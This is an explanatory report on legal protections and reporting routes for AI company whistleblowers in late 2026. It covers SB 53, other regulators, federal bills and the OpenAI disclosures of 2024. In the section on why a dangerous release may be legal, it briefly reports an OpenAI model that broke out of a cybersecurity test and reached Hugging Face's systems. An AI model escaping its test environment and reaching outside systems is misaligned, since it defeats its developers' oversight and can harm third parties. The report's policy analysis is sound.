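Ruth's letter to the authority would not make the public more likely to believe her claim while it stayed confidential, because they wouldn't know about it. It could still persuade the officials who read it, and that may be enough to get the battery off the shelves.

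A complaint about President Trump's July 2019 phone call with the president of Ukraine shows the delay before an internal report can affect what the public believes. As Joseph and colleagues recount, a member of the intelligence community reportedly took the complaint to the inspector general, a watchdog inside the executive branch. The inspector general judged it to be of "urgent concern" in August, but Congress did not learn of it until September. An experienced official had taken the claim seriously for weeks without any effect on public belief. The White House later released a record of the call, which people could compare with the complaint.

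That complaint was unusual because it became public. *The Ukraine Whistleblowers and the Rise of Partisan Whistleblowing* (2019), an opinion article in Common Dreams, says that the public typically never hears of complaints made through these channels. Publicity did not bring agreement, and according to the article, Republicans questioned whether the case involved whistleblowing at all.

The value of an official announcement as evidence depends on how far officials have got with the complaint. News of an investigation gives Ruth's claim some support if the authority usually rejects weak complaints, and a published test result gives it much more. A long silence is hard to interpret, since the authority may have dismissed the complaint, still be working on it or have settled privately with the company.

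### No experiment yet on AI insiders

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary the route an AI company insider takes and measure whether people believe the claim. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) draws lessons from existing cases instead. It notes that employees may find it hard to tell whether they have reasonable cause to think a system is high-risk before anyone has released or used it, a difficulty that bears on credibility. The paper suggests that a whistleblower office could include a body to advise them.

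Outsiders would find an AI researcher's warning even harder to judge. Ruth's claim concerns a temperature that somebody can measure, whereas the researcher may be warning about what a model could do next year, using evidence that only the company holds. This secrecy resembles that in the national security cases, and it would lead observers to rely more on what the whistleblower had given up. But a sacrifice is also weaker evidence in a dispute about the future, because many people are sincere and some of them must be wrong.

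Some claims by AI insiders are easier to check, such as the claim that a company skipped a safety test it had promised to run. A vignette experiment could use that claim and leave readers unsure whether it is true. It would vary whether the employee told the company's compliance team, a regulator or a newspaper, and whether the recipient had confirmed any of the claim. Readers would separately rate how likely the claim is to be true and how sincere the employee seems. Detecting a small difference between two versions (a *d* of 0.2) with 80% probability takes about 390 readers per version, or roughly 2,400 for all six versions.

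## The routes open to AI company staff at the end of 2026

By the end of 2026, the attorneys general of California and New York, the European Union's AI Office and the SEC would all accept a report from someone at an AI company. An experiment on AI insiders would need a regulator for the employee to tell, and the common claim that none exists was out of date by then. An office that accepts a report may still have no power to act on it, and the law doesn't always protect the person who sent it. Both problems are worst when the company has broken no law.

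Suppose Judith tests models for dangerous capabilities at a large AI company in San Francisco. The company is about to release a model, and she believes the release could kill thousands of people because the model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. The company's own tests put the model below the level at which its safety rules would block a release. Judith thinks the testers gave up too soon and that a patient user would get much further. The release is legal, and the company has followed its rules, published every document that California requires and described its test results honestly.

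### Which dangers California's law covers

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was above the revenue threshold. The number of frontier developers has probably grown since, as companies have trained larger models.

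California already protected employees who reported what they reasonably believed to be a violation of the law. That rule would not have covered Judith, who doesn't think her company has violated anything. SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger. In the text published by the California Legislature, the danger must be "specific and substantial" and must result from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of these things:

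- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Judith's fear fits the first item. She needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, so she keeps her protection even if she is wrong. The Act excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a similar form, so her company could reply that the model only repeats what anyone can find in a textbook.

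Other serious dangers fall outside the definition. LawAI points out that the risk of a cyberattack doesn't count, however large, if a person directs the model to carry it out. A model that threatened hundreds of people through separate incidents might not count either. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes chatbots that have encouraged users' delusions and so contributed to mental health crises. An employee reporting that harm would have trouble showing that it met the single-incident rule or fit the list.

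The threshold can also make a smaller risk reportable while excluding a larger one. Suppose one model is almost certain to cause an incident that kills 40 people and injures nobody else, while another has a 2% chance of causing one that kills 1,000. The expected number of deaths is about 40 for the first model and 20 for the second, but only the second can be a catastrophic risk under the Act. Even the second might not qualify, because the Act doesn't say how likely a risk must be to count as "material". LawAI worries that employees who can't do such calculations confidently will say nothing.

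### Why a dangerous release may be legal

Legislators usually ban a harm after somebody has suffered it, but AI staff often worry about harms that have not happened yet. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that protection limited to legal violations therefore misses many of the most serious risks from frontier AI. Their example is the OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They conclude that it is unclear whether American law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body.

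SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks, but that part of the Act would have protected the employee only if she also had reasonable cause to fear more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. According to TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*, the incident did no serious damage. A court should judge the employee by what she could reasonably have feared rather than by what happened, but a company's lawyers would mention the outcome. Someone who correctly predicted the escape but expected only modest damage would not have been protected under that part of the Act.

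SB 53 also narrows the gap by turning some of a company's promises into legal duties. A large developer now breaks the law if it doesn't comply with its own framework, fails to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The general California rule protects any employee who reports such a violation to a government agency, whatever their job.

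If Judith's company had skipped a test that its framework requires, a colleague in marketing could report it safely, and the claim would be fairly easy to check against the company's records. Judith claims instead that the company ran its tests and drew the wrong conclusion. Her claim is harder to check, and the company would not have broken a promise even if she is right.

### Who counts as a covered employee

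SB 53 protects reports of a danger that breaks no law only if they come from "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to injury or damage.

Judith is probably covered, because her job is to assess these risks. It is uncertain whether the definition covers other staff. LawAI suggests that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, since they guard the weights. A narrow reading might include only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. A product engineer who sees Judith's test results has to decide whether to report them before any court has ruled on which reading is correct.

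In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an article for the San Francisco Public Press, Winshell (2025) reports that early drafts of the bill covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Legislators replaced dozens of lines between 2 and 5 September 2025, and the final amendment limited protection to covered employees. Winshell notes that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

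Companies often hire contractors for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. If a contractor rather than Judith had got the virus instructions out of the model, SB 53 would not protect the contractor for reporting it, unless a court agreed that he was in effect an employee. Outside organisations that a company pays to evaluate its models have no protection either.

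The main argument for the narrow class is that its reports should be better informed. LawAI criticises the limit but lists this as an advantage, because the people responsible for safety incidents are likely to be the best placed to assess the risks. The argument is reasonable, because if thousands of employees with no relevant expertise reported fears about a model, officials would have trouble finding Judith's report among them, and each report would be weaker evidence of a real danger.

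But the argument doesn't support the Act's limits on who is protected. The Act excludes contractors who red-team models, even though they have the expertise. It already requires reasonable cause, so people with no basis for their fears aren't protected, and an attorney general can give less weight to a report from someone who never saw the tests.

The bill's sponsors narrowed it to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. They dropped a requirement for independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and tightened several definitions. According to one of Winshell's sources, companies wanted to reduce the risk of bad publicity and exposed trade secrets.

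Protecting secrets is a good reason to limit who may receive a report, but a weaker reason to limit who may make one, because SB 53 could have exempted contractors' reports to the attorney general from California's public records law, as it does covered employees' reports.

The strongest defence of SB 53 is that it removed no one's existing protection. Employees outside the covered class can still report violations, and there are now more kinds of violation for them to report. LawAI regards this as the law's major success, though it calls the whistleblower provisions as a whole only a partial success.

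### What happens if the company retaliates

If Judith's company sacked her for her report, SB 53 would make her case easier to prove. She would have to show that the report was probably a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company would then have to show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have sacked her anyway for legitimate reasons. She could also ask a court to stop the retaliation while the case continued, and if she won, the court could make the company pay her lawyers.

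SB 53's rule on evidence matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of misconduct, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. The rule is meant for disputes like this, but it applies only to reports that the Act protects, and concerns about child safety would usually fall outside the Act's definition of catastrophic risk.

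The sources disagree about whether a whistleblower could recover damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and expects more litigation over what a court can award. LawAI believes that a whistleblower who sued would be entitled to damages. The new section mentions legal fees and court orders but not damages, although it lets employees keep any remedies they have under other state laws. LawAI is probably right that Judith could claim some damages, but she might first have to argue in court that she is entitled to them.

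The official penalty of up to $10,000 for each breach of the state's whistleblower rules in California would not deter a large company. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that counts as large under the Act, takes in that much in under eleven minutes. The same company could owe up to $1 million for failing to publish a required document.

### Using the company's own channel

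SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. Judith would use it as follows:

1. She describes the danger without giving her name. At this stage she needs only to believe "in good faith" that the information indicates a danger covered by the Act or a violation of it.
2. The company sends her an update every month on its investigation and on what it has done.
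3. At least once a quarter, the company shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any of them whom the report accuses.

This channel can reach people who understand the evidence and are able to change the release. No official body in the United States offers both that understanding and that power. Young's experiment suggests that two-way communication helps an anonymous report. A monthly update partly fits that finding, but SB 53 requires the company only to send Judith updates, not to ask her questions.

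Timing is a weakness. If the release is two weeks away, Judith might not receive her first update until after the release. The board might not see her report for three months.

Judith could also be identified easily, even if she reports anonymously. If five people ran the virus tests, a report that describes the tests in detail has at most five likely authors. LawAI notes that the Act doesn't explicitly forbid companies from looking for the author, and that a channel open only to covered employees makes the search easier. It also worries about who runs the channel. A company's lawyers owe their duty to the company, and an executive might be responsible for the decision Judith is questioning.

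The Act's two standards of belief create another risk. Good faith is enough to use the channel, but protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause. If Judith reported an honest hunch and the company identified her, she might have no claim under SB 53 even though she had used the channel correctly.

Some companies had written policies before California required a channel. OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024. In that month's version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements (agreements not to criticise the company) to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. The companies made these commitments themselves and can rewrite them.

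A policy about breaches is also of limited use in a case like Judith's. Whoever receives her report could find that the company followed its rules. She needs someone who will reconsider the test results or the rules themselves, and a compliance channel may not lead her to that person. Her own manager might be more useful, and SB 53 protects her if she tells someone with authority over her.

### The survey on staying quiet

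A survey from October 2026 seems to show that AI staff rarely speak up inside their companies. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that Movchan Agency found 82% of AI workers had stayed quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity, the company shares that make up much of many AI employees' pay.

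The headline describes these as safety concerns, but the question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy". The 82% would therefore include people who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales demonstration. Such people may be common, since nearly a quarter of respondents thought their company overstated what its AI could do. The share who kept quiet about safety in particular could be much lower.

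The "AI workers" Movchan Agency surveyed could include staff at any firm that builds products with somebody else's model. Unless most respondents worked for frontier developers, the 82% doesn't show how Judith's colleagues behave. It is also the share who had ever kept quiet, and someone can stay silent in one meeting and write to a manager the next day. The figure therefore doesn't contradict Brown's finding that most people who saw wrongdoing at work had raised a concern.

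Respondents' reasons are more informative than the headline result. SB 53 protects Judith from dismissal by her current employer, but it does not stop other companies from refusing to interview her because she is on a blacklist.

### California's attorney general

Judith could report to California's attorney general, directly or through a hotline. The Act protects her on the same terms as if she reported internally, and she doesn't have to do that first.

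California's attorney general can investigate and sue a company that may have broken the law. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that he served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September as part of a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He told TheWrap that scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic was "a top priority for our office". Only he can sue for SB 53's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

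But Judith's report doesn't allege a violation, and LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene without one. He could investigate whether the company had misdescribed its tests, but if it hadn't, he would have no obvious way to delay the release. SB 53 lets him pass her report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. LawAI adds that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

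Officials may also lack the expertise to assess a report. An official would need to understand biology and model testing to decide whether Judith's company had stopped its tests too soon. LawAI recommends that the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives companies' incident reports, obtain specialist help. Without experts, an office might not know when to use its power. Experts would be useful even in an office with no power, because they could still warn the company or the legislature.

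From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about covered employees' reports. The public will learn nothing from reports like Judith's until the first annual report, which should show whether anybody uses this route.

### New York and the SEC

In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited workers who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to send confidential complaints through a secure portal. A law firm's summary on Mondaq lists the laws she could use. New York's SHIELD Act requires companies to protect personal data, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorised access to computers. The RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

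The invitation covers unsafe conduct, but these laws mostly concern hacking, data security and disclosure. None of them plainly forbids the release of a dangerous model that the company has described honestly. Judith can therefore send her report through the portal, but these laws don't clearly allow New York to stop the release.

Protection depends more on where people work than on which portal they use. New York's general whistleblower law protects workers, including contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and LawAI notes that the danger can be to a single person. Workers must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer first, with exceptions such as an imminent and serious danger. A contractor in the company's New York office could therefore have more protection than Judith's contractor colleague in San Francisco. Judith could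 send her complaint to New York too, but she probably could not rely on New York's employment law. SB 53 might not protect that complaint either, because New York's attorney general is not obviously the "federal authority" or the California official that it names.

The SEC has investigators, powers to demand evidence and a programme that pays awards. Because it is a federal authority, SB 53 would protect Judith for reporting a catastrophic risk to it. But the SEC enforces securities law, so Judith would need to show that her company had misled investors. Legal 500 describes charges that the SEC brought and settled against two investment advisers that had made misleading claims about their use of AI. Judith would have a similar case if her company had told investors that no test found a danger when one had. Her company described its results honestly, so she has little to offer the SEC. The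 2024 complaint about OpenAI concerned agreements that might have discouraged staff from talking to the SEC, rather than the safety of a model.

### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union, wherever they are based. It opened a reporting tool for insiders in November 2025. Insiders can report and answer follow-up questions anonymously.

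European law comes closest to giving Judith a recipient with both expertise and power. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, which include large-scale harm to public health and safety. A release that breaks no rule in California could therefore breach the AI Act if the provider has not adequately addressed the danger. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can require measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to risks.

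These powers are new, and the office may not have enough staff to evaluate a model before its release. If a model were withdrawn in Europe, it would still be available elsewhere, and someone there could use it to make a virus.

Judith's protection is weaker than the office's powers. Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the EU's whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The Directive covers contractors as well as employees, and protects relatives who work in the same field from retaliation. SB 53 doesn't protect relatives, which LawAI regards as a particular problem around San Francisco, where both members of a couple often work in AI. But the Directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it would be unlikely to stop a dismissal in San Francisco, though it could protect a colleague in the company's Paris office who had reasonable grounds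 to believe that the company had breached its duty to mitigate systemic risk. SB 53's list of protected recipients doesn't include a European authority.

| Recipient | Who has protection | What the person must reasonably believe | What the recipient could do about Judith's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or company channel | Covered employees in California | A catastrophic danger or a violation | Repeat the tests, or delay or change the release |
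| California's attorney general | The same | The same | Pass the report on; sue if the company has broken the law |
| New York's attorney general | Workers in New York, including contractors | A violation, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Investigate possible violations |
| SEC | Covered employees in California; under securities law, people who report to the SEC | A catastrophic danger, or a securities violation | Investigate what the company told investors |
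| EU AI Office | Workers in the EU, including contractors | A breach of the AI Act | Evaluate the model, demand changes, or restrict it in the EU |

### Going to a journalist

SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to the press, even, as LawAI points out, in extreme circumstances with an imminent danger. California's general rule doesn't protect them either, because it covers only reports to government bodies and to people inside the company who can deal with the problem. New York's law also doesn't protect disclosures to the press.

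SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make or enforce a contract that stops a covered employee from reporting to the recipients the law lists. A confidentiality agreement therefore can't prevent Judith from showing her test results to the attorney general. But if she gives them to a newspaper, SB 53 doesn't stop her company from enforcing the agreement, and she could lose her job and be sued.

European law offers more protection. The Paris colleague could go to the press under the conditions in Article 15 of the Directive, but he would still need to believe there was a breach. A colleague in London might be in the best position, because British law can protect a press disclosure about a danger even if no law has been broken.

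In California, where several of the largest AI companies have their headquarters, insiders have the least protection when they go to the press, the route that can inform the public. By the costly-signalling argument, this risk could make a press disclosure more convincing, but it will also deter some people who have good evidence.

### The federal whistleblower bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people at AI companies anywhere in the United States who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let outsiders steal AI technology, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that they were reporting one of these. Judith would easily qualify, and she would not have to estimate casualties or prove that she was a covered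 employee.

Sayidali and colleagues consider the bill the strongest proposal so far. They point out that federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe before someone may speak. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to force retaliation disputes into private arbitration, but it offers no financial reward. As introduced, it protects reports to managers, federal officials and Congress, so it wouldn't protect Judith's call to a newspaper either.

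The bill was not law at the start of December 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still seeking additions to the defence bill at the end of November. If neither version passes before the new Congress meets in January, sponsors will have to start again.

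### Proposals to override state laws

While the federal protection remains a proposal, Congress and the White House have considered preempting, or overriding, existing state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, asked for comments on a statement that some of these laws conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. SB 53 therefore remained in force in December 2026.

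The White House has also discouraged new state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue. It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to try again in the coming session.

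In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft combined whistleblower protections with a three-year limit on state laws. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of that bill lists no whistleblower protections. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, and the summary gives SB 53 as an example of the laws the bill is aimed at.

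That version might have left Judith's protection in place, since protecting employees isn't one of the three subjects. But it could have weakened protection for everyone else at her company, because employees outside the covered class may report only violations. If Congress cancelled SB 53's duties to publish a framework and report incidents, there would be fewer violations to report.

Trahan changed her approach on 19 November, after Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Her new summary proposes "floor preemption", under which a state law stays in force if it is more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text had not appeared by 29 November. Lau and colleagues add that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The technology industry still wants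 one national standard. At the debate Keith describes, Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group, argued that differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have given Judith the American official she lacks, by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the company had broken no law. A provisional order could have lasted 45 days and a final one 90. Ignoring an order could have brought penalties of up to $10 million a day. Outside evaluators licensed by the government would have had to report such a risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of finding it.

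The FRONTIER Act would not protect employees who report to the Secretary. Grassley's bill would protect them, but it would not give any official new power over models. If Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act, Judith could still report safely to the Secretary, but only because SB 53 protects covered employees who tell "a federal authority". An employee of an AI company in a state without such a law could also write to the Secretary, but might have no protection for doing so.

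## OpenAI in 2024: a board memo, a complaint to the SEC and an open letter

In 2024, disclosures by OpenAI insiders reached the board, a regulator and the public. Most of the protections that Judith could use at the end of 2026 did not exist then. Leopold Aschenbrenner had sent the board a memo about weak security, and lost his job that spring. Daniel Kokotajlo revealed that he had refused to sign an exit agreement, then helped to organise an open letter. One or more insiders, who remain anonymous, complained to the SEC.

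### Aschenbrenner's memo and his dismissal

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. He argued in his memo that the company's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or the key ideas behind its models. He described what followed in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Transformer summarises in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

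By his account, he first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, who mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board apparently pressed the company's leaders about security. The leaders were very unhappy with him, and HR gave him a formal warning. If this is right, the memo got a worse reaction when he sent it to the board than when he showed it to managers, although both were internal reports.

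OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for an alleged leak. He had written a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures and, according to NDTV, sent it to three outside researchers for feedback. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do anything a human brain can) by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner said that he had removed anything sensitive, that staff often shared such documents at the time, and that OpenAI had already published a similar timeline. He also said the company told him it was dismissing him, rather than giving him another warning, because of the board memo.

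OpenAI denies this. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, quotes the spokesperson Liz Bourgeois as saying that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation". The two accounts can't both be right about the memo. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, thought that Aschenbrenner's story looked bad for OpenAI if true and complete, but warned readers that they had heard only one side. OpenAI later gave its side in the denial, but without evidence. The HR warning itself would be better evidence than either statement.

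The accounts also differ about the security incident. The Times linked the memo to a breach in early 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from staff discussions about its technology. But CryptoSlate quotes Bourgeois as saying the company had dealt with that breach and told the board before Aschenbrenner joined. If so, it can't be the incident that happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo, and either Aschenbrenner was describing a different incident or someone has the dates wrong.

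Fortune (2025) reports that Aschenbrenner published a widely read manifesto on the future of AI two months after OpenAI dismissed him, and then used it as the investment thesis for a hedge fund.

The memo's effect is harder to trace. In late May 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee that includes a former head of the National Security Agency, but no published source links the committee to the memo. The public learned of the 2023 breach only in July 2024, when two anonymous sources described it to the Times. Executives had told staff in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no customer information, and they did not tell the FBI, because they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

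The Times also reported that there was little evidence in mid-2024 that existing AI was a serious national security risk. A reader could therefore accept everything Aschenbrenner wrote about the company's security and still doubt that a theft would do much harm. His warning mattered most for later, more capable models, which outsiders could not test.

Aschenbrenner's dismissal is usually described as punishment for an internal report, but if OpenAI's account is correct, he was dismissed for sending a company document to outsiders. He had not gone to a regulator or a newspaper before his dismissal, so his case provides little evidence about the risks of either route.

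### The agreement that Kokotajlo refused to sign

Kokotajlo spent two years at OpenAI, mostly forecasting how AI would develop. He announced in April 2024 that he had resigned because he thought the company was neglecting safety in its hurry to build AGI. At first he did not mention the exit agreement. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reconstructs what happened next.

Departing employees who signed the agreement promised never to criticise OpenAI or reveal that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and broke it, risked losing their vested equity, the shares in the company they had already earned. Only those who refused could discuss the terms without breaking a promise.

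On 11 May Kokotajlo confirmed on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, that he had not signed. He said the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at between $1.7 million and $2 million. If it was worth $1.7 million, the family would have had about $300,000 left without it.

He disclosed that the agreement existed and what it cost to refuse it, but he was not yet warning of a particular danger. He wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise the company later but was not sure what he would want to say, and that he was "a bit scared of media attention". He was also still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

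On 17 May Vox published the journalist Kelsey Piper's investigation of the agreements. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the provisions for taking equity back, but Vox later reported that he and other senior leaders had approved those provisions. In a memo to current and former staff, OpenAI said it had never cancelled any vested equity. It promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and to release former employees from the clause, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

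AIWI writes that Kokotajlo "forfeited" the equity, but by the company's account he kept it. He still took a real risk, because he made his decision before OpenAI backed down. The difference between risking the equity and losing it matters to the argument that sacrifice makes a claim more believable, because by the time he signed the open letter in June, the company had publicly promised not to take the equity.

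AIWI counts Kokotajlo among the insiders who tried internal channels first. But its timeline of his case starts with his public resignation and includes no earlier report to a manager or the board.

More than 500 people may have signed the clause, according to an estimate in a LessWrong post that AIWI cites. Only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them from it, but OpenAI may have released the rest too, since few people would announce it. Anthropic, a competitor, said in July 2024 that on 1 June it had begun removing similar terms from its severance agreements, and that it would not enforce the old ones.

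Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down in response to media coverage and that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. The company remained free to write a similar clause again until California limited such contracts in 2025.

### The order of routes in the "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), published on 4 June. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Three well-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

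The signers wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to share that knowledge with governments. They considered ordinary whistleblower protection inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to accept four principles.

The first asks companies not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money an employee has already earned. The second asks for a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees can reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The third asks companies to let employees raise concerns with any of those recipients or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.

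The fourth principle sets out when an employee may publicly share confidential information about risks:

1. If no adequate anonymous process exists, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".
2. Once there is one, the signers "accept that concerns should be raised through such a process initially".
3. If other processes have failed, the company should not retaliate against employees who share the information publicly. They should still avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

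Unlike an internal-first sequence, the letter's order does not rank the board above regulators. An employee who took a concern straight to a regulator through the anonymous process would have followed that order, because only going public comes later. The EU's Directive is similar in that it lets people skip the internal report but attaches conditions to going public.

The letter is less specific than the Directive. The Directive sets deadlines, but the letter doesn't state how long an employee must wait before concluding that a process has failed. It also doesn't state who decides whether a process is adequate, or name an independent organisation.

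The third and fourth principles are also hard to reconcile. Read alone, the third lets employees voice concerns publicly at any time if they reveal no trade secrets, but the fourth says that "concerns" should go through the anonymous process first. The fourth principle's opening sentence is about confidential information, so the requirement to use the process first probably applies only to that information. On that reading, an engineer could tell a newspaper that she thinks her company is reckless, but would have to use the process before giving the newspaper confidential test results.

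AIWI summarizes the fourth principle as a request that companies not retaliate against employees who share confidential information. It leaves out the condition that other processes must have failed, which makes the request sound more radical than it was.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She pointed to the new Safety and Security Committee and to an anonymous staff hotline opened in April. A company hotline would have met the second principle only if it could also pass concerns to regulators and an independent organisation. By the same standard, Judith could go public immediately in 2026 because California requires only an internal channel, but the law would not protect her if she did.

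Google did not reply to reporters. None of the named signers appears to have lost a job over the letter. Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and two of the former OpenAI employees now work at Anthropic. Outsiders cannot tell what happened to the anonymous signers.

### How the complaint to the SEC reached the newspapers

The insiders who complained to the SEC did so in June, after OpenAI had promised to change its exit agreements. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed up on 1 July with a seven-page letter to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's law firm, lists the four violations that the letter alleged:

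- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, although the agreements contained violations.
- Employees had to give up the financial awards that Congress had created to encourage reporting.

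The press coverage in May had focused on the promise not to criticise OpenAI. The complaint raised a broader concern, because a rule requiring consent could also stop current employees from talking to the government.

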